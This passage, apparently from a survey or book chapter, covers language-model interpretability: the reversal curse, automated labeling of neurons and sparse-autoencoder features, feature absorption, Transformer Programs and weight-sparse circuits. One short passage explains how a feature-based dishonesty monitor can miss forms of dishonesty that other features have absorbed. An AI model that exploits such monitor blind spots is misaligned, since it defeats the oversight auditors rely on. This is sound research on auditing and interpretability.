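Yet Bielik-11B never declined in 1,600 answers, and neither did the largest models from two other families. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found only 2 refusals in 2,520 answers about athletes, although a third of the athletes were made up. Models therefore have to be trained to decline when a name is unfamiliar. Gemma-4-12B did decline, in 52% to 64% of answers about real people but only 3% of those about real cities. Predicting whether it will decline requires knowing the type of question as well as how familiar the name is.

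Familiarity may also influence which answer a model invents. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be better known than the right ones, or to appear often alongside the entity in the question. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found evidence against a general preference for famous names. It tested models on questions about scientists, each with two candidate answers. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For example, one GPT model's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper traces the errors to associations between particular people and attributes, such as awards or institutions. The false Karpathy answer fits this explanation, since Karpathy and the paper in that example are both strongly associated with deep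 learning.

An auditor can't rely on a familiarity score to confirm that a model declines whenever it lacks a fact, because a familiar person can have unfamiliar papers. In Prolog, a query for a specific paper fails if the database has no matching fact or rule, however much else it contains about the author.

### The reversal curse

A language model can also fail to retrieve a fact stored during training if the question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included facts about other people in both orders, which could have helped the model learn that such facts are reversible.

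The researchers then asked about the facts in new wordings:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

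Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they took the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right and asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of them, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for her son. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data stated each fact in each order.

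The researchers suggest that the way training works may explain this. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model's weights so that A makes B more likely, which may add information about B to the model's representation of A. That step doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B, so B's representation may gain no information about A.

If the sentence is in the prompt, however, a model can easily reverse it, because it can attend to both names, as in the tests with Ann and Bob, and doesn't need to retrieve the fact from its weights.

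Graded matching doesn't by itself cause the reversal curse. A phone book sorted by name uses exact matching, but it is little help to someone who has only a number. Conversely, the Neural Theorem Prover matches names by similarity, but it keeps Prolog's variables and can answer a query from either end. The curse appears to come from how training stores facts, so changing the training should help, and several papers report that it does:

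- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared models with different training objectives. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, forward and backward, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.
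- *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) kept ordinary left-to-right training and changed only the training data. The paper reports that even a one-layer transformer could then learn to answer reversed questions.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also traces the problem to left-to-right prediction, which trains a model to predict B from A but not A from B.

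A model may get better at answering reversed questions without storing a single fact that it can use in both directions, as Prolog does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained partly to predict missing words from the text on both sides. The models learned to answer reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity those questions ask for. Their activations suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. Anyone correcting a fact in such a model should therefore check both directions, because changing one entry may leave the other unchanged.

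Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts without any change to its weights. In tests of 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and reversed questions. Reasoning may help with a reversed question, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, because the model can list candidates and then recall each one's mother, which is the direction it knows. A wrong answer or a refusal therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a fact. In Prolog, by contrast, if a search finishes without proving a fact, that fact doesn't follow from the database.

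## Putting into words what a feature responds to

Lindsey and colleagues chose the names "known answer" and "unknown name" for features in Claude after looking at what those features responded to. Such labels make a graded response read like a rule. For example, a feature might respond with a strength of 9 to "snake", 4 to "ski" and 0.5 to "this". The label "words starting with S" doesn't show that the feature responds more strongly to "snake" than to "ski", or that it responds weakly to "this". If symbolic programs are readable largely because of their labels, as Wentworth argues, then a reader of a network needs to know how accurate its labels are.

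### How a feature gets its label

Researchers first labeled individual neurons, the units inside a network's feed-forward layers. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts' directions overlap slightly.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to isolate these directions. Its encoder has a vector for each of many thousands of features. The encoder takes the dot product of each vector with the model's activations, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by a second vector and sums the results to reproduce the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features at zero on most tokens. This matching is graded, but unlike softmax it can return exactly zero.

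There are far too many features for people to label by hand, so language models do most of this work. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar pipeline for sparse autoencoders:

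1. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. They give another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts in which the feature is active. Each excerpt has 32 tokens, with the active ones marked and their strengths listed.
3. Llama writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.

Labeling a million features this way costs about $200, but checking the labels costs much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about $5 labeling 540 features and $45 scoring the labels.

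### How labels are scored

A score measures how well another language model can predict the feature's behavior from the label. There are three common methods:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the scorer reads several excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature.
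- In fuzzing, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

The methods can disagree about the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the marks directed the scorer to words such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence contains such a verb. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognize a marked address but couldn't tell which part of it would activate the feature.

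The score also depends on the choice of excerpts. OpenAI computed each neuron's score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a bad label can pass this test. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The test can catch the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

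A feature's strongest examples also don't show what it responds to more weakly. Paulo and colleagues had Llama label one feature twice. Given the strongest examples, Llama described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range of strengths, it added other kinds of separation and words such as "buff" and "Buffy". On excerpts from the whole range, the first label scored 0.74 on detection and the second scored 0.93.

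Using the whole range can also make a label worse. One feature's strongest examples were about food, and Llama used them to write a sensible label that scored 0.89 on detection. When Llama was also given weaker examples, it missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Over several hundred features, the two methods did about equally well, with a median detection score of 0.72 for labels from the strongest examples and 0.74 for labels from the whole range. People who labeled 100 of the features did about as well as the language models on detection and fuzzing, which suggests that many features are hard for anyone to describe briefly.

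### One label at two thresholds

To check a label as a rule, a researcher has to decide how strong a response must be to count as a match. Suppose the researcher measures a feature labeled "words starting with S" on 1,000 words, 100 of which start with S.

| Strength of the response | Words starting with S | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 57 | 3 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 33 | 57 |
| 0 | 10 | 840 |

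Precision is the share of matched words that start with S. Recall is the share of words starting with S that produce a match. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| What counts as a match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response above 0 | 90/150 = 0.60 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0.72 |
| A response above 5 | 57/60 = 0.95 | 57/100 = 0.57 | 0.71 |

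The two thresholds give nearly the same F1 but very different rules. With a threshold of 0, a match is weak evidence that the word starts with S, but no match is good evidence that it doesn't. With a threshold of 5, a match is almost conclusive, but the rule misses 43 of the 100 words. The label is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which rule applies.

Precision also depends on how common the matching words are. If the text contained 9,000 other words instead of 900, and the feature responded to the same proportion of them, precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.13 at the lower threshold and from 0.95 to 0.66 at the higher one. This is a concern for published scores because researchers often test labels on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, while Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text.

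No threshold recovers the ten words starting with S that produce no response at all.

### Testing labels as claims

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for both kinds of error. About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6% of the collection, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If the neuron didn't respond, that counted as a false positive. The researchers then searched a large collection of text for words the neuron did respond to, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. Words that didn't fit counted as false negatives. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

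The neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and only 50% of the examples they responded to fit the label. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. In the worked example, the feature is the detector, so the terms are swapped.) The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels assigned to random neurons. The labels contain information, but even these highly rated ones are wrong about as often as they are right. Among the 300, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with higher F1.

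The errors have different causes. One neuron with the label "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and responded to days only when they followed "on". GPT-4 seems to have described this neuron's pattern badly, and a better label might fix the error. Another neuron, labeled as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones. In at least 6 of 100 labels that the researchers inspected, the unexpected words were opposites of the expected ones. Opposites tend to occur in similar sentences, so graded matching may be partly responsible here. Most often, the neuron also responded to a second group of related words that had nothing to do with the label. This happens when one neuron represents several concepts, which is also possible in a network of exact matchers.

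The wording of the labels can also be ambiguous. If a label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it's unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might describe neurons better.

### Whether the model uses what the label describes

A neuron can respond to numbers without the model using it to work with numbers. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They used the neurons' labels to choose ones for numbers, verbs or places, then patched those neurons' values from one input into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first input.

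They compared this with choosing neurons at random and with choosing neurons that responded strongly to the relevant words in the test inputs and weakly to the rest. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as the random ones. Those chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than those chosen by response. Choosing by response had the advantage of using the test inputs, but its results show that the right neurons existed and that choosing by label missed them.

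The effect also required hundreds of neurons at a time. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so labeling neurons one by one may be part of the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders are easier to label. The table gives median scores, and "neurons" means only the 32 most active at each token.

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
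|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 autoencoder features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 autoencoder features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A label based only on those texts would omit the feature's effect on the output, which is the most useful fact about it.

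### A letter feature that skips "short"

First letters make a good test of autoencoder features because anyone can check the answer. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted the model Gemma-2-2B with text such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined its activations at the word "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from examples with known answers. They found the autoencoder feature closest to that direction and compared how well the two detected the letter.

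No autoencoder did as well as the probes. In layer 3, feature 6510 of one autoencoder appeared to respond to words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but completely inactive on "short". Feature 1085 was active on that word instead and seemed to respond only to variants of "short".

The model still used the first letter of "short". Feature 1085's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does. But on "short", feature 1085 was about five times as strong as feature 6510 usually is, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature and ablated only what was left.

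Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the pressure to keep features inactive. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions *s* and *t*, each of length 1. An ordinary word starting with S has activations *s*, and "short" has activations *s* + *t*.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector of the S feature | *s* | *s* − *t* |
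| Decoder vector of the "short" feature | *t* | *s* + *t* |
| S feature's value on an ordinary S word | 1 | 1 |
| S feature's value on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature's value on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both versions reproduce the activations perfectly, but absorption needs one active feature for "short" instead of two. If 20% of the inputs are other words starting with S and 5% are "short", absorption lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25, so training favors it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another.

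The S feature in effect follows the rule "starts with S and is not 'short'". The exception is as sharp as a rule in a logic program, so graded matching isn't the cause. An exact matcher trained to use as few rules as possible per input might learn similar exceptions. The label can mislead people because it doesn't mention these exceptions, and someone who looks only at the feature's strongest examples won't find them.

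In the artificial data, absorption was sometimes only partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, the autoencoder's value for it could drop from 1.00 to 0.22 instead of 0. A word with a value of 0.22 would still count as a match with a threshold of 0, but not with a threshold above 0.22.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained themselves on two other models. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that kept fewer features active. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. Exceptions are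 harder to count for concepts such as dishonesty, because there is no dictionary of right answers to check against.

### How far to trust the scores

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the scores themselves. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means that each feature keeps its score whatever changes, and a share near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next.

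| What changed (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Some features behave differently in different kinds of text, so the second row is not all noise. But a new draw from the same text should make little difference. In simulation and detection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another only about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so scores are safer for comparing groups of features than for picking out one feature with a trustworthy label. Van der Ben and colleagues warn, however, that differences between types of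 autoencoder were also small compared with the effects of the procedure.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that test items can reveal their answers. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, had stored fuzzing tests in which the feature's strongest response was usually on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979 on 500 features, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

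This makes a high score on such a test weak evidence for a label, though it doesn't show that the language models relied on the mark's position. In the few items where the position and the right answer disagreed, they rarely followed the position. Chen therefore built simulation tests from excerpts that started at random points, and compared the real labels with shuffled ones. Over 49 features, a commercial model called Jev achieved a correlation of 0.331 with real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Labels help to predict a feature's response, but on this fairer test they leave most of its variation unexplained.

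Other recent work tests more of a feature's range. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labeling model gets excerpts grouped by how strongly the feature responds, and the scorer predicts which group a new document belongs to. This tests whether the label describes a graded response rather than a yes-or-no rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with excerpts in which a similar feature is active but the labeled one isn't, so a label that is too broad should score lower. By contrast, a prompt for checking labels in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) makes the strongest response in each excerpt the main evidence. This may select clear labels well, but it puts less weight on the weaker responses, where "buff" and "Buffy" turned up.

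### Showing examples instead of words

Before language models could write labels, some researchers explained a network's decision without words, by showing what the input resembled. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet, an image classifier of the kind Rudin recommends. It learns a set of prototypes, each corresponding to a small part of a training picture, such as the head of a particular bird.

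*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) says that the network divides a picture into a 7 by 7 grid and computes a vector for each location. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) says that the network then measures the squared distance between each prototype's vector and the vector at every location. The closer the best match, the higher the prototype's similarity score. The network multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of a similar network without prototypes.

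This form of explanation keeps the degrees of similarity that a label leaves out, but it relies on the network's measure of similarity matching people's, and the two can differ. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that barely noticeable changes to a photograph could make ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head with another bird's belly, and that ordinary JPEG compression could also change its similarity scores. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how alike the matched parts looked, and the ratings often differed from the network's scores. The explanations also led people to trust wrong predictions.

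Even when two pictures look alike, a viewer can't tell whether the network matched their color, their shape or something else. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing several training examples for each prototype. If the examples have different shapes but are all the same shade of blue, the viewer can guess that the network matched color. That guess is also a label, and it needs the same testing as one written by a language model.

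### What an inexact label is good for

A label can still be useful for prediction without being an exact rule, just as "dark clouds mean rain" is useful despite its exceptions. If a researcher has measured that a feature responds strongly to 57% of words starting with S and to very few others, they can use the label to make predictions with a known error rate. The measurement has to come from text similar to the text they will apply the label to, and it has to include weak responses if those matter.

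The reply is only partly right about explanation. A label can suggest which feature to examine after a surprising output, and an ablation can then show whether that feature affected that output. But the search can't be limited to features with promising labels. Someone relying on labels to learn how Gemma-2-2B found the first letter of "short" would have started with feature 6510 and found nothing. Chanin and colleagues found feature 1085 by measuring the effect of every active feature, whatever it seemed to represent.

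The reply fails for auditing. Suppose a company blocks a model's answer whenever a feature labeled "dishonesty" is active. If more specific features have absorbed some forms of dishonesty, such as false statements about taxes, the block will miss them, and lowering the threshold won't help because the feature's value in those cases is zero. As with induction heads, a low average error rate would not reassure an auditor. If the auditor has examples with known answers, a linear probe is probably a better detector, as it was for first letters. It would still need testing on kinds of dishonesty missing from those examples.

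## Turning a graded matcher into exact rules

If a label can leave out exceptions without anyone noticing, an auditor might prefer exact rules, or at least an equally firm guarantee. Researchers have pursued these in three ways. Some train a network whose matches are exact by the end of training. Others train an ordinary network and then simplify it. Still others leave the network as it is and prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

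### Training a network that becomes a program

RASP (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) is a programming language that describes what a transformer can compute in terms of exact operations. Its `select` operation compares every query with every key and returns match or no match, and its `aggregate` operation collects values from the matching positions. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. Because researchers know which program a compiled network runs, they can use the network to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also compiles RASP programs into transformers.

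Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, work in the other direction. They train a transformer on examples and then convert it into a Python program that behaves identically. This is possible because they restrict what the network can learn:

- Each position stores a fixed set of named variables, such as the token and its position, in separate parts of the vector. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and stores its result as a new variable.
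- Each value of the query variable matches exactly one value of the key variable.
- The head attends only to the nearest matching position. If nothing matches, it attends to the first token.

The last rule gives the head a definite result for a failed match, which softmax lacks. The networks can also contain heads that count matches and feed-forward layers that work as lookup tables with two inputs.

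Training normally adjusts a network in small steps, but a choice between two variables can't change by a small amount. Friedman, Wettig and Chen therefore train a probability for each option and run the network on samples drawn from these probabilities. Early samples blend the options, while later ones consist almost entirely of one option. After training, they keep the most probable option for each choice, so the matching is graded during training and exact afterwards.

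In their simplest test, the network reads letters and numbers such as `a1b2b2a` and has to give the number that followed the last letter earlier on, which here is 1. The trained network got every test example right using two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head. Part of the induction head's Python code reads as follows, where `attn_1_output` is the token that the first head copied:

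```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
```

Redwood's exact rule captured only part of what an ordinary induction head did, but in this network the rule is the whole head.

The other tests used inputs of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the rest. The table shows the best network for each task and the length of its program after automatic shortening.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
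|---|---|---|
| Count how often each letter occurs | 100.0% | 160 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 713 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 733 |
| Count how many letters share a frequency | 98.40% | 423 |
| List letters by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |

Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, especially when Friedman, Wettig and Chen doubled the maximum length and the number of symbols to 16. In the hardest of these settings, the exact network's accuracy trailed the ordinary transformer's by more than 50%.

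The programs are exact but not always sensible. In one sorting program, a head checks whether the input contains a 1 when filling an early position, or a 4 when filling a later one. If it finds the number, the program becomes more likely to output it there. Together, many such rules of thumb give over 99% accuracy. A reader can follow every step in an ordinary debugger and still struggle to see why the program works, much as Digital's engineers struggled with thousands of exact rules.

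Friedman, Wettig and Chen think the main problem is finding a good program, not expressing it. A person can write a short program that reverses a list of any length: find the length, subtract the current position, and copy the token from the resulting position. The restricted network could run this program but didn't learn it. On lists of up to 16 tokens, networks trained from random values reached about 24% accuracy. When the researchers set both heads and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand, and the network learned the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. When the network also had to learn the second head's matching rule, accuracy was between 18.5% and 40.3%. A likely reason is that training can improve a nearly correct graded rule step by step, while a nearly correct exact rule may work no better than a wrong one.

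The exact network lost less accuracy on some language tasks, and on one it did better than an ordinary transformer of similar size. At finding names of people, places and organizations in news text, it had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary transformer. On four text classification tasks it was at most 3 points worse. The classification tasks are fairly weak tests of matching, though, because on two of them a model that ignored word order did about as well as either transformer.

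The language programs also bring back the problem of labels. For the news text, each word has four variables, and training assigns each variable one of 32 possible values. One value covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and another covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". Matching is exact, since two words either share a value or don't, but the program calls these values `V09` and `V03`, so a reader has to work out what they represent. *Weights to Code* (2026), which has the same aim as Friedman, Wettig and Chen, extracts readable programs from a design it calls the Discrete Transformer.

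### Keeping graded matches but cutting connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a different restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They kept dot products and softmax but made most of the network's parameters zero, by setting all but the largest values in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

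They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needs these units.

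One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so from the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type.

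Another task is to decide whether to close one list or two nested ones. One head gives nearly equal weight to every token, so its output is the average of a number that is high at opening brackets. A second head acts as a threshold and responds only if this average is high enough. The feature is graded, since its strength represents how deeply the lists are nested, but Gao and colleagues could use it to predict two failures:

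- If two opening brackets occur among 10 tokens, they make up 20% of the average, but among 100 tokens they make up only 2%. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one, and the model did make this mistake.
- Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and the researchers fooled the model in this way too.

Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the small circuit helped predict how other networks would behave. This doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism.

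Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. For a given total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

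The researchers therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, and they call these results preliminary.

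*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single parameters instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Is the obstacle grading or density?

The sparse models suggest that dense connections are a large part of the problem. These models' matching is as graded as any other transformer's, but reducing the number of connections was enough to let researchers draw a complete circuit for closing a string, explain what each part did, and predict when a bracket counter would fail.

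Transformer Programs are both exact and sparse, so they can't settle the question alone. Each head reads only three variables, and each query value matches only one key value. Friedman, Wettig and Chen also tried a version in which a query value could match several key values. The matching was still exact and accuracy was similar, but they found that the extra matches made the programs harder to understand.

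They also considered letting heads rank the matching positions by a score. To understand such a head, a reader would need to know the order of all possible keys for each query value, instead of the one key that matches. They argue that grading by itself therefore makes even a single head harder to understand, but they didn't measure the effect.

Gao and colleagues tested how much their circuits depend on graded activations by allowing each unit only two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Others needed more values, such as the bracket counter, which has to distinguish no list, one list and a nested list. With the total number of parameters fixed, models with fewer zero parameters had larger circuits, and those circuits tolerated two values better. Making a model sparser may therefore make it less exact.

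This evidence comes from small models, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand, partly for their apparent simplicity. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. The evidence also supports explanation and prediction better than auditing. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9, so the other 32 could matter on other inputs. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than freezing units at their average values. In a Transformer Program, an auditor can list every pair of values that a head can match, and the same is true of the DeepSoftLog constants that match only themselves.

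### Simplifying a trained network

Most trained networks have neither restriction, so researchers often simplify one and study the simpler copy. An early example is rule extraction, which Omlin and Giles, among others, applied in the 1990s to recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and keep their memory in a vector. A common method clusters similar vectors and treats each cluster as one state of a simple machine. Each rule gives the next state for a given current state and token.

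In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified copies of transformers still behave like the originals on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer models on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. To predict the next closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The trained models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

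The researchers then simplified the second layer's only attention head in three ways. They kept only the few most important dimensions of its queries and keys, replaced each query and key with the center of the nearest cluster, or gave all the attention to the position with the highest match score.

With only four dimensions, the copy matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Simplifying the vectors by clustering caused the same problem. The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lose finer differences that matter on harder strings. An auditor who studied such a copy might underestimate what the original model can do.

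Giving all the attention to one position caused the opposite error. This copy agreed well with the original on familiar and new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. On those strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most weight but still answers wrongly because other brackets also receive too much. The exact copy gives those other brackets no weight, which removes the mistake. Graded matching directly causes this difference, so an auditor who tested the exact copy would miss failures of the real model.

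Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Copies with fewer dimensions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, lowered agreement on these characters to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on another language. These figures count only cases that the original got right. The copies showed no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of the code help predict the brackets.

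A simplification based on more varied data might do better, but a method that keeps only the largest variations between vectors will still drop an important feature if it accounts for little of that variation. Similarly, if researchers measured the high percentages for exact versions of attention heads on familiar text, the percentages could be lower on other text.

### From trained weights back to code

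A more recent method starts with a complete translation of the network instead of an approximation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer like GPT-2 can be translated into a program, written in a variant of RASP, that gives the same output on every input. The proof assumes that a linear operation can replace the network's layer normalization. For every head, the program contains tables of match scores for each pair of tokens, each pair of positions, and each token with each position. It also traces every path that information can take through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with the number of layers.

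To get a readable program, the researchers remove parts that have little effect and, where they can, replace learned tables with standard operations such as `k == q`. They accept the program if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The two agree on an input only if all the predictions that mattered in training are the same.

The method often recovered short programs from small models trained on artificial tasks, such as copying with an induction head, finding the most common symbol and counting brackets. It worked on models that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, and failed on the others. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that the models it failed on work in a more tangled way that no short program can describe. Some of them may also not meet the method's assumption about layer normalization, which tends to hold for the models that handle longer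 inputs.

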